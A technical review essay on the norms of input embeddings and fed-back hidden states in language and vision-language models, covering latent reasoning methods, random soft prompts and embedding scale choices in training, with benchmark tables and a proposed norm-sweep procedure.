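Ovis 2.5 is a problem for the slow-turning account. Li and colleagues report norms of 64.00 for its image vocabulary and 1.38 for text, a ratio of 46, yet image and text tokens changed at nearly the same speed.

The figure of 64, however, describes the rows of a table and not necessarily the vectors that enter the language model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ovis*, introduced the design, and the *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same one for the newer model. The network turns each image patch into a probability distribution over a list of "visual words". Its input vector is the weighted average of their embeddings:

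$$V_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{i,k}\, e_k ,$$

where $v_{i,k}$ is the probability of word $k$ for patch $i$ and $e_k$ is that word's row in the table. Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. If the rows are at right angles and have norm 64, the average has norm

$$64\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k v_{i,k}^2}.$$

A patch that matches only one visual word keeps the full norm of 64. If its probability is spread equally over 10 words, the norm falls to 20, and over 100 words it falls to 6.4. Reaching the text norm of 1.38 would take about 2,150 equally likely words. Lu and colleagues found that the distributions in the original Ovis were sparse, so the image vectors are probably still longer than the text vectors, but the ratio could be far below 46.

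Li and colleagues trace the table's norms to the SigLIP2 vision encoder and give their standard deviation as 0.71. If every entry of a 4,096-entry row is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the row norms have an average of 64.00 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which exactly match the measured values. Most rows therefore seem to have kept the norm of a standard random initialization, so the norm of 64 is weak evidence of the input norm the model requires.

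Measuring $\|V_i\|$ on real images would show how strong the counterexample is. If the norms are about 5, Ovis resembles Kimi-VL, where the difference in speed was also modest. If they are near 64, the layers must be producing larger updates for image tokens than for text.

### What joint training can adapt

Training the language model together with the image components could produce such updates, because image tokens have directions of their own. The final training stage of Ovis changes all the weights, including the language model's. Krojer and colleagues found a large difference between their frozen models and Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images. In Qwen2-VL, the cosine similarity between an image token and its input vector fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 by the end, when the token was about 84 degrees from its input vector.

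Joint training doesn't always have this effect. LLaVA-1.5's language model was also trained on images, but its image tokens still change slowly. The amount of training may matter, since Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Li and colleagues argue that training on pictures also forces the text embeddings to grow to compensate for the gap in norm. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, the average text norm rose from 0.80 to 0.90, but this only reduces the ratio of image norm to text norm from about 71 to 63. From Qwen2 to Qwen2-VL, the average text norm fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. The clearest growth is in the two markers around an image, whose norms reach 2.15 and 1.40 in Qwen2.5-VL. These markers could have grown for reasons unrelated to the norm of the image tokens, because the model has to recognize where a picture begins and ends.

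### Separating the norm from the rest of the change

An added normalization layer shortens the image tokens and gives them all nearly the same length, including the few very long ones. LayerNorm also subtracts each token's mean from its entries, and its learned gain and bias can then change the token's direction. The layer also alters the gradients, so the projector, the vision encoder and the language model all end up with different weights. The improved scores show that adding the layer can help, but not that the shorter norm is the reason.

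Changing only the norm of the image vectors in a trained model avoids these side effects but creates a mismatch, as it did with textual inversion. Shortening LLaVA-1.5's image vectors to the text average could show whether their length makes their direction change slowly. But if the model then gave worse answers, that might only be because its weights are fitted to longer vectors.

A cleaner comparison would be to train several models with the same added layer, each with its gain fixed to give a different image norm, such as 1, 2, 5, 15 or 50. All image tokens in a picture would then have the same norm, and the models would differ only in that norm. Li and colleagues came close to this with their standard gain of 1, but they used that version to compare the layer's parameters, not benchmark scores. Detecting effects of one or two points would require several seeds per norm, and a text-only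 test before and after training would show whether the improvement on MMLU also depends on the norm.

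## Feeding hidden states back as inputs at a suitable norm

In latent reasoning, a language model's last-layer hidden state becomes its next input, in place of a word's embedding. The norm of this state can be hundreds of times that of a text embedding. In the one published test of only rescaling the hidden state, the improvement was small and could be due to chance. Such tests need controls because, in experiments, inserting random vectors has also changed a model's accuracy, sometimes by 30 points.

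### From written steps to hidden states

A language model usually reasons by writing out intermediate steps. At each position it outputs one token, and the next position takes only that token's embedding as input, so the rest of the last layer's output is lost.

Coconut, a method from 2024 that *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes, skips the choice of a token. If $h_{t-1}$ is the last hidden state at one position, the next input is simply

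$$z_t = h_{t-1}.$$

After several such steps, the model goes back to producing text. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compared this method with written reasoning in three Llama models, all fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems. The paper also tested two other kinds of input. One was an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and the other was the paper's own mixture of such an average with a hidden state. The scores are averages over four arithmetic tests.

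| Model | Input and output matrices | Written steps | Hidden state | Averaged embeddings | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 29.9 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | tied | 50.5 | 50.3 | 44.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate | 61.7 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 |

Feeding back the hidden state did by far the most damage in the model with separate input and output embedding matrices. In a tied model, training pulls the final hidden state towards the output row of the expected token, which is also that token's input embedding. Separate matrices lack this connection, so much of the damage may have come from the hidden state pointing in the wrong direction. However, the models also differ in size, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hidden state's direction from that of its length.

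### Why the returned state is long

When a sublayer adds an output $u$ to a hidden state $x$, the squared norm becomes

$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u .$$

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fill the GAP*, use this identity to explain why norms grow with depth. If updates are on average at right angles to the residual stream, the last term averages to zero, and each update adds its own squared norm to the stream's squared norm on average. With updates of constant size, the norm would grow only as the square root of the number of sublayers.

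The norm grew much faster in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm of an ordinary token's hidden state rose by about 4.5 percent per layer, almost fivefold in total. The sublayer outputs grew at about the same rate. They must have pointed partly in the same direction as the existing hidden state, because adding them at right angles would have produced far less growth. One proposed reason for the growth is that normalization makes it hard for a layer to cancel old information exactly, but easy to overshadow it by adding something slightly larger. The norm grew even faster in the smallest GPT-2, but it fell across some layers of certain other models.

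This growth determines the length of the returned state only if the model takes the state before the final normalization. Monet-7B, an image-reading model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes it afterwards. Miao and colleagues found that the returned state was still about 4.7 times as long as an image embedding and 290 times as long as a text embedding. The final RMSNorm has a learned gain vector with a norm of 240.7. If the gain is unrelated to the sizes of the normalized entries, the returned state has about the same norm, and the two ratios then give the other lengths:

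| Vector in Monet-7B | Approximate norm |
|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.83 |
| Image embedding | 51 |
| Final state, normalized, before the gain | 60 |
| Final state after the gain | 241 |

The text and image values are close to those that Li and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-VL. Before the gain, the final state is only slightly longer than an image embedding, so the gap of 4.7 comes almost entirely from the gain, which averages about 4, rather than from growth through the layers.

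The size of the final gain is partly arbitrary. In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, multiplying the gain by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 makes the returned states 10 times as long but leaves every logit unchanged. A state's length at the output is therefore a poor guide to the length it should have as an input.

The gap also exists in text-only models. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured average norms of about 45 for last-layer states and 3 for input embeddings in Qwen3-1.7B, and reported a ratio of roughly 14. The model's width is 2,048, and a normalized vector of that width has a norm of 45.3 before any gain. The close match suggests that normalization set the length of the last-layer states here too.

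### Very long tokens inside the model

Some methods take the hidden state from an earlier layer, where a few tokens with very large norms, which act as attention sinks, can distort the average. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) found that the feed-forward sublayer in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B raised the first token's average norm from 3.49 to 932.25. Ordinary tokens later in the text averaged 46.88 after that layer. In a 20-token text with one such first token, the mean norm would be 91, almost twice the norm of an ordinary token, but the median would be unaffected.

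When Wang and colleagues removed all the attention sublayers and ran each vocabulary token separately, the hidden states of full stops and newlines still reached very large norms. In first position, even random vectors reached larger norms than ordinary tokens, though sometimes smaller than those of real first tokens. A vector inserted there may therefore end up with a large norm whatever its original norm, which is another reason to avoid this position in tests.

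The model also depends on these high-norm tokens. Removing the component that triggers the jump in norm kept norms low but led to poor text. Correcting every unusual hidden-state norm could therefore make the output worse.

### Rescaling Monet's hidden states

Miao and colleagues tested norm matching on Monet without any retraining. If $\hat v_t$ is the state that Monet would normally feed back, they replaced it with

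$$\tilde v_t = \bar n\,\frac{\hat v_t}{\|\hat v_t\|},$$

where $\bar n$ is a running average that starts from the norm of the current picture's embeddings. This makes the state about 4.7 times shorter and leaves its direction alone. They used HRBench4K, which tests the perception of details in large pictures, and MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Model | HRBench4K | MathVista |
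|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without latent reasoning | 68.13 | 68.50 |
| Monet-7B | 70.75 | 61.30 |
| Monet-7B with rescaled states | 71.63 | 63.30 |

The scores are consistent with test sizes of 800 questions for HRBench4K and 1,000 for MathVista, which would make the gains 7 and 20 questions. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, but a paired comparison is more precise because both versions of Monet answered the same questions. If rescaling corrects $a$ wrong answers and makes $b$ correct ones wrong, the net gain is $a-b$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{a+b}$ if the changes are due only to chance. The MathVista gain therefore reaches two standard errors only if at most 100 answers changed between right and wrong, and the HRBench4K gain only if at most 12 did.

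Miao and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.4 points for other experiments. These come from scoring the same outputs repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions or on the training run.

The gains are too small to justify their calling the norm gap a practical bottleneck. On MathVista, rescaling recovered only 2.0 of the 7.2 points separating Monet from its base model. However, Monet was trained with states of norm 241, so shortening them afterward could have done harm, as it did with textual inversion. The test shows that Monet tolerates a nearly fivefold reduction, but not how well it would work if trained at the shorter norm.

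### What a learned projection adds

Miao and colleagues' own method, GAP, also changes the direction of the returned state. They first ran principal component analysis on about a million image embeddings. This finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and 629 of the 3,584 possible directions captured 95 percent of the variance. A small network then turns the normalized final state into 629 coefficients $c_t$, and the next input is

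$$\hat v_t = P c_t + \mu ,$$

where $P$ contains the 629 directions and $\mu$ is the mean image embedding. During training, the method compares $\hat v_t$ with the embedding of a helpful extra picture, such as a copy of the original with guide lines drawn on it, and penalizes the squared distance. Errors in length and direction both increase this penalty.

The full method scored 73.25 on HRBench4K and 71.00 on MathVista, compared with 71.88 and 68.90 for a version that predicted all 3,584 entries directly, without the projection. That version also learned from image embeddings, so its outputs should already have had roughly the right length. The full method's advantage therefore probably comes from restricting the direction or from having fewer numbers to predict. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested alternatives such as a random set of directions.

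They also ran the finished model with its coefficients replaced by random noise, under the same norm-matching rule:

| Input at the latent positions | HRBench4K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No latent tokens | 71.25 | 69.40 |
| Random coefficients | 70.38 | 69.00 |
| Predicted coefficients | 73.25 | 71.00 |

At a matched norm, the predicted content added 2.87 and 2.00 points. More than half of the method's average gain over the original Qwen model was present without any latent tokens, so that part must come from the training.

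### Other ways back to the input space

An average of token embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them, so averaging avoids excessive length. The recommender model of Su and colleagues averages a learned set of 64 vectors. They argue that rescaling a hidden state would correct its length but not its direction. When they fed back the raw state and also trained every intermediate step to predict the answer, training diverged within the first epoch. It is unclear whether length or direction was responsible, and a run with rescaled states would help to separate them. An average can also come out short, as with the visual words in Ovis. For example, 64 equally weighted vectors of norm 3 at right angles to each other give an input of norm 0.375.

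The mixture in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* is

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e ,$$

where $h$ is a hidden state and $e$ the averaged embedding. The weight $\alpha$ is misleading if the two have different norms. With norms of 45 and 3, as in Qwen3-1.7B, and vectors at right angles, an equal mixture points only 3.8 degrees away from the hidden state. For both parts to contribute the same length, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.06. Matching the norms before mixing would give $\alpha$ its intended meaning.

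LatentMAS, a system in which several models exchange hidden states, uses a fixed matrix instead. According to *SkillMem* (2026), it computes

$$\tilde e = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}} ,$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output matrices and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. This expresses the hidden state as a combination of output rows and then replaces each row with the same token's input row. It needs no training and can change both length and direction. In a tied model, however, the two matrices are the same, so $W_a$ is normally the identity matrix and changes nothing. Qwen3-1.7B is tied, so its returned state would still be about 14 times too long without a separate rescaling step.

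### Separating length from content

If a model does better with its own hidden state inserted than with no inserted vector, the improvement could come from the information in the state or merely from the presence of a vector of that length. Inserting a random vector of the same norm helps distinguish these explanations, because it preserves the length without the information. *LIFE-VLR* (Lin, Shu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on LVR-3B, a latent-reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For 512 questions about photographs, the researchers filled eight latent positions with copies of one vector and left the picture and question in place.

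| Repeated vector | Its norm | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own first state | unchanged | 50.78% | 260 |
| First state from another picture | matched to the own state | 48.83% | 250 |
| One random vector for all questions | median for first states on training pictures | 48.83% | 250 |
| Zeros | 0 | 48.44% | 248 |

LVR-3B answered 10 fewer questions correctly when a random vector of similar norm replaced the content, and using zeros instead of the random vector lowered the count by only two more. These results suggest that content mattered more than length, but each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, and a difference of 10 answers reaches two standard errors only if at most 25 answers changed between right and wrong. In another test on the same questions, LVR-3B scored 46.88 percent with four of its own latent states and 47.66 percent with none.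 It made little use of these states, so its scores can't show much about the ideal length of inserted vectors.

A further experiment by Lin and colleagues controls direction more tightly. They turned each state towards the embeddings of the relevant part of the picture and then restored its norm. As controls, they turned the state by the same amount in a random direction or towards features from the wrong picture. They measured the amount as

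$$\delta = \frac{\|z-h\|}{\|h\|} = 2\sin\frac{\theta}{2},$$

where $h$ and $z$ are the states before and after the change and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The second equality holds because the norms are equal, so matching $\delta$ also matches the angle. Turning towards the correct region gave higher accuracy than either control at every strength. The largest gain over the unmodified model was about 1.4 points, or seven questions.

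One result in the same paper doesn't separate the effect of a state's norm from that of its content. Taking the returned state from layer 3 instead of layer 36, without retraining, raised average accuracy on nine tests from 50.51 to 51.95 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to better visual information in the early layers, but the layer-3 state also skips the final gain, so its norm is probably very different. They also trained a model that took the last state before normalization, and it averaged 50.57 percent, almost the same as the standard version. This suggests that a model can adapt to either scale during training, but it doesn't rule out an effect of norm when the source layer changes after training. Rescaling the layer-3 states to the norm of the layer-36 states would test for that effect.

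Zeros can also do much more damage than they did in LVR-3B. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) replaced the returned states on problems that a model had solved using latent reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.3 percent with zeros, but only by 9.5 points with random vectors of the same norm. Skipping the latent step lowered accuracy by 19.0 points. Most of the damage from zeros therefore came from the missing norm, and a researcher who had tested only zeros could have mistaken it for the effect of losing content. These percentages are all multiples of 1/21, so the test may have included as few as 21 problems. Because the model had already solved all of them, any change could only lower the score.

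### Random soft prompts

Random vectors can also affect models that never trained with latent reasoning. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted 10 to 20 of them into mathematical prompts. The method draws every entry from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu_E$ and variance $\sigma_E^2$ of all the numbers in the embedding table. At width $d$, the expected squared norm of such a vector is

$$d\,(\mu_E^2+\sigma_E^2),$$

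which is exactly the average squared norm of the table's rows. The random vectors therefore match the vocabulary's typical length, while their directions are unrelated to any token.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for one random draw per setting. The last four rows use base models, which have no chat training, prompted with either plain text or a chat format that doesn't suit them.

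| Model and prompt format | No vectors | Vectors before the prompt | Vectors at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.75 | 76.35 | 86.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.45 | 94.92 | 95.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.29 | 85.29 | 84.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | 84.15 | 84.31 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain text | 77.86 | 74.30 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat format | 58.30 | 56.41 | 75.97 |
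| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chat format | 37.45 | 67.02 | 50.64 |

Vectors with no learned content changed accuracy by −30 to +30 points. The large gains occurred where an unsuitable format had already lowered the score, so the vectors may have weakened the format's effect. The vectors' position also mattered. In Llama, vectors placed before the prompt displaced the usual start token from the first position, which may have disturbed the attention sink.

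The appendix of *From Noise to Diversity* reports something close to a norm sweep in a text-only model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, tested on 500 competition problems. The random vectors were rescaled to between 0.25 and 4 times the mean token norm. Across this sweep and a similar one of $\sigma_E$, accuracy stayed between 73.52 and 74.32 percent, compared with 73.00 percent without the vectors. These differences are within the variation between random draws. The number of vectors had a clearer effect, with accuracy falling to 71.08 percent when 128 were used.

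The paper concludes that the vectors need a suitable magnitude but no particular content. In its sweep, random vectors worked across at least a sixteenfold range of magnitudes. Meaningful vectors might not work across the same range, because changing their magnitude could lose information that random vectors don't carry.

Trained soft prompts were hardly better than random ones. In the same 1.5B model, replacing the vectors from three training methods with random ones changed accuracy from 72.33 to 75.13 percent, from 74.07 to 73.80 percent, and from 72.87 to 73.67 percent. Shuffling the entries within each trained vector, which preserves its norm exactly, also caused no consistent loss. In the 7B model, trained vectors from two of the methods kept an advantage of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

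The inserted vectors did affect the model, though. When the learning rate for one of these methods, TTSV, was 1,000 times higher, accuracy fell from 72.33 to 4.20 percent. The paper treats this as evidence that the model is sensitive to the vectors, but their large norm is a likely cause. At that learning rate, a full AdamW step changes each of the 1,536 entries by about 1, so the step has a norm of about 39. The resulting vectors probably had far larger norms than any in the sweep. Shrinking them to an ordinary norm would show whether norm alone caused the collapse.

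### A procedure for inserting any vector

These experiments suggest a procedure for inserting a vector of any origin:

1. Choose a reference norm for the kind of position the vector will occupy, using the table below. Avoid the first position unless it is the subject of the experiment.
2. Rescale the vector to that norm after any embedding multiplier. For a vector inserted at a later layer, rescale it at that layer.
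3. Repeat the test at 1/4, 1/2, 2 and 4 times the reference norm without changing the direction. Use a wider range if the candidate reference norms differ by more than this.
4. At every norm, run several random vectors of the same length. Where possible, also insert a vector from another example at that length. Include a run with no inserted vector.
5. Use the same questions throughout and record how many answers each change corrects and spoils.

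| Position | Reference norm |
|---|---|
| Text | average norm of text embeddings at the first layer, weighted by how often tokens occur |
| Image | median norm of real image tokens at the first layer |
| Latent step the model has trained on | median norm of the states it received in training |
| Later layer | median hidden-state norm there, without the first token and other very long ones |

The choice can change the target norm greatly. In Monet, the first three rows give about 0.83, 51 and 241. Monet's latent steps stand in for pictures, so 51 is a reasonable target, but the model learned to process vectors with a norm of 241, so a sweep should include both.

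If $A_{\text{own}}(n)$ is the accuracy with the vector of interest at norm $n$, and $A_{\text{rand}}(n)$ the average accuracy with random vectors of that norm, then

$$A_{\text{own}}(n) - A_{\text{rand}}(n)$$

estimates what the vector's direction contributes at that length. The change in $A_{\text{rand}}(n)$ as $n$ varies estimates the effect of length when there is no useful content. If the random vectors' accuracy stays flat while the difference shrinks at large norms, the extra length is interfering with the model's use of the content. If both accuracies fall together, the long vector is probably disrupting the model whatever its direction.

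## Choosing the input scale when a model is trained

Rescaling the embeddings of a trained model tests how well weights fitted to one input scale work at another. When a developer instead chooses a different scale before training, the weights adapt well, and models trained with input norms about 35 times apart reach similar benchmark scores. The choice of scale has more effect on training itself. Very short embeddings can produce large gradients that destabilize training, and very long ones raise the final loss.

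### What the weights can adapt to

Doubling every embedding in a trained pre-norm model is equivalent to halving every sublayer's output. During training, the sublayers can compensate by learning to double their outputs, so the input scale hardly limits which functions the network can compute. It does affect where training starts and how fast each part learns.

A developer can make the input vectors $m$ times longer by multiplying each row of the embedding table by $m$ after the lookup, or by initializing the table with entries $m$ times larger. The two methods train differently because AdamW moves each table entry by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. If the table entries have a typical size $\sigma$ before scaling, both methods give input vectors with entries of size $m\sigma$. The multiplier also scales the update to $m\eta$, so the relative change is still $\eta/\sigma$, whereas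 the larger initialization leaves the update at $\eta$ and reduces the relative change to $\eta/(m\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.0004$ and $m = 45$, the input vector changes by 2 percent per step with the multiplier and 0.04 percent with the larger initialization.

Weight decay adds another difference. If a weight's updates are mostly noise, each step shrinks the weight by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds a random change of about $\eta$. Growth and shrinkage balance when $2\eta\lambda\sigma^2 = \eta^2$, which gives

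$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} .$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0004$ and weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight size is 0.045, regardless of the training text. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) argues that weight decay holds weights at this size and keeps them from learning a scale that suits the data. A separate multiplier avoids this constraint, so it is not redundant even though the embedding table could in principle learn the same scale.

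### Why the square root of the width

A common default is to initialize the embedding table's entries with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, as *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does. Every row then starts with a norm of about 1, but its individual entries get smaller as the model gets wider. Multiplying the row by $\sqrt d$ brings its entries to about 1, the usual size of the entries in a normalized vector.

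In a tied model, a developer can't get the same result by storing larger entries, because the output layer uses them too. The normalized final state has a norm of about $\sqrt d$, so a row with random entries of size $s$ gives logits of typical size $s\sqrt d$. Entries of $1/\sqrt d$ give logits of about 1. At a width of 2,048, entries of 1 would give logits of about 45, and the untrained model would make random predictions with extreme confidence. A multiplier after the lookup avoids this because it lengthens the input vectors without changing the output rows.

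Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, give a further reason, which also applies to models with separate matrices. Training sends gradients backwards through the network, and a normalization layer multiplies them by about $1/\sigma_x$, where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the entries it receives. Short embeddings therefore lead to large gradients in the early layers. For a feed-forward sublayer with its skip connection, the gradient can grow by a factor of at most

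$$1 + \frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt d + \sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the entries in its two matrices and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is its inner width. The derivation assumes normally distributed entries and leaves out the nonlinear function.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, a width of $d = 2{,}304$ and an inner width of 9,216. Its embedding entries start at about 0.013, which puts the limit for the first layer at about 40. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d = 48$ raises the entries to 0.63 and lowers the limit to 1.8. Without the multiplier, the second term of the limit grows with $\sqrt d$, which fits reports that larger models are less stable.

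### Loss spikes and final loss

Takase and colleagues tested this by training GPT-style models on web text with and without the multiplier. The table gives their perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Learning rate | No multiplier | Multiplier $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.001 | 29.96 | 28.09 |
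| 350 million | 0.0001 | 34.51 | 35.66 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.001 | training failed | 20.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0005 | 22.58 | 21.29 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0001 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
| 13 billion | 0.0003 | training failed | 14.47 |
| 13 billion | 0.0001 | 15.12 | 15.25 |

At the lowest learning rate, the models without a multiplier did slightly better at all three sizes, so larger input embeddings are not better in themselves. The multiplier helped by making higher learning rates usable, and those gave the best models.

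Applying LayerNorm to the embeddings worked as well as the multiplier, with a perplexity of 21.29 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. LayerNorm removes almost all differences in length between token embeddings, so a model trained this way apparently doesn't need those differences.

Embeddings can also be too large. When Takase and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the entries to 5 or 50, they saw no loss spikes, but the validation loss was higher than at 1. At a width of 2,304, these values give norms of 240 and 2,400. The turning formula suggests that the loss was higher because the sublayers' initial outputs are much too small to turn such long vectors, so the sublayers' weights have to grow a great deal first.

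Not every team found the same benefit. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that add learned vectors for short sequences of tokens to each token's embedding. After training on 300 billion tokens, the first attention sublayer's output was about ten times as long as the embedding it was added to. If the two are at right angles, adding the output turns the embedding by about 84 degrees. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d$ or applying LayerNorm to them lowered the training and validation losses by 0.02 but had no significant effect on stability. These models keep a large share of their parameters in the embeddings, so they may be hurt more than ordinary models when the first layer's output is much larger than the embeddings.

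Several large models use the multiplier. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) adopts it on the advice of Takase and colleagues, with initial table entries of $0.5/\sqrt d$, so the first layer's input entries start at about 0.5. Besides Gemma, the report lists xAI's Grok-1 and Grok-2 as using the same multiplier.

Walsh and colleagues dealt with short embeddings in OLMo 2 another way, by exempting them from weight decay. They found that decay gradually shrank the embeddings while the gradient norm rose. A run with decay had a spike score of 0.16, compared with 0.092 for a similar run without it. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that exempting the embeddings made little difference and that decay was slightly better. The danger from decay therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

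A single extremely short embedding does little harm in a transformer. Liu and colleagues shrank the embedding of one mid-sentence token in Llama-3.1-8B from a norm of 1 to $10^{-30}$. The largest entry in its gradient stayed between 56 and 98, because attention in the first layer restores the vector's length.

Some newer models replace most or all of their attention with gated recurrences, such as Mamba. In these models, a token with a near-zero embedding can also close the gate through which earlier tokens would reach it, so its vector stays short for several layers and each normalization magnifies the gradient again. In some of them the gradient exceeded $10^{30}$. Standard training code squares the gradients to compute their total norm, which overflows to infinity at this size. The code then divides every gradient by infinity, setting them all to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued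 training one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on Telugu text, this zeroed the new gradients on about 20 percent of steps.

### Norms that nobody chose

Exempting the table from weight decay has the side effect of letting its entries grow. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, traced this growth through the public checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The entries grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.068 after 40,000 steps and 0.153 after 300,000, which correspond to norms of 0.9, 3.1 and 6.9 at the model's width of 2,048. Meanwhile, weight decay shrank the gains that set the size of the sublayer outputs. The raw embedding's share of the squared length of the stream entering the second layer rose from almost nothing at 10,000 steps to 18 percent at 40,000 and 92 percent at 100,000.

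To test the cause, they trained small networks of the same design, each with a width of 1,024, using three random seeds per setting. Loss is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| What weight decay applied to, besides the matrices | Norm of frequent tokens | Embedding's share at layer 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither table nor gains | 7.7 | 5% | 4.354 |
| Gains only, as in OLMo 2 | 6.6 | 77% | 4.302 |
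| Table only | 2.5 | 0.7% | 4.393 |
| Both | 2.5 | 32% | 4.359 |

The embedding's share differs by a factor of about 100 between settings, but the losses differ by less than 0.1 nats. Applying weight decay to the embedding table raises the loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The shorter vectors may not be the only cause, since decay also affects how quickly the rows change direction.

Changing the scale after training did more damage. Nakatsuka and Kubo multiplied the embedding table and all the output gains of the public model by two, which should nearly preserve the balance between embeddings and sublayer outputs, but the loss still changed by 0.1 to 0.5 nats.

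An embedding table's norm also affects how fast a model can learn new embeddings. When Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the whole table with random vectors and retrained it at a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints recovered more slowly, partly because each step was small relative to the longer rows. To check this, they divided an early checkpoint's learning rate by the factor by which the table later grew (1.5 to 2.25), which reproduced that part of the delay to within about 0.04 nats. They recommend scaling the learning rate of new embeddings with the typical entry size of the old table.

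### Fixed token codes at two scales

These experiments all trained the embedding table, whereas *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) kept the input vectors fixed and trained only the rest of the network. Each of the 49,152 tokens has a unique 16-bit code with no learned meaning, which the model repeats 128 times to fill its width of 2,048. The output matrix is separate and trained as usual.

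A code with $h$ ones has a norm of $\sqrt{128h}$, which is 11.3 for $h = 1$, 32 for $h = 8$ and 43.8 for $h = 15$, the most ones in any token's code. In a second version, Bochkov rescaled every nonzero code to a norm of 0.905, the norm of a learned table's rows at initialization. Both models are pre-norm with rotary positions, so the scale matters mainly through the skip connection.

Bochkov trained these models and one with a learned table on 100 billion prediction targets each. They have 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the other tests are multiple-choice. All scores are percentages.

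| Test | Raw codes | Normalized codes | Learned table | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.75 | 44.52 | 47.72 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.53 | 64.39 | 66.04 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 52.40 | 53.34 | 57.79 | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 55.33 | 57.46 | 58.56 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 70.51 | 71.49 | 72.69 | 1.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.00 | 35.00 | 37.80 | 2.2 |

Normalization raised five of the six scores and lowered the OpenBookQA score, by only 15 questions out of 500. On LAMBADA, it closed about a third of the gap to the learned table. Its advantage on LAMBADA was also 1.8 points about halfway through training, but this comes from the same pair of runs, so it is not independent confirmation.

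Bochkov trained only one large model per setting, so the standard errors cover the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training. In a smaller study with three seeds per setting, validation perplexity varied by almost 5 percent between seeds. That study didn't include normalized codes.

Between 48 and 100 billion targets, however, WikiText perplexity fell from 20.71 to 18.69 for a model with raw codes and one extra layer, but only from 20.36 to 20.17 for the normalized model. The extra layer may explain part of this difference, but the result makes it hard to call the shorter inputs better overall.

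Normalization also changed two things at once, making a typical input about 35 times shorter and removing the variation in norm between tokens with few and many ones. Training two more models would separate these effects. One would use codes all scaled to a norm of 32, and the other would use the raw codes all divided by 35, which preserves their relative lengths.

The safer conclusion is that the network adapted to both scales. The version trained on raw codes had no way to shorten them, yet it scored within three points of the normalized version on every test in the table. The code for token 0, which marks the start and end of a text, is a special case because it consists only of zeros, and normalization leaves it unchanged. If the context contains only this token, every hidden state is zero and the model gives all tokens the same probability.

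### Keeping every vector at length one

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, removed the choice of an input norm altogether. Their training code rescales every embedding row to a norm of 1 after each step, and the model does the same to the hidden state after each sublayer. The attention update is

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha\,(h_A - h)\big),$$

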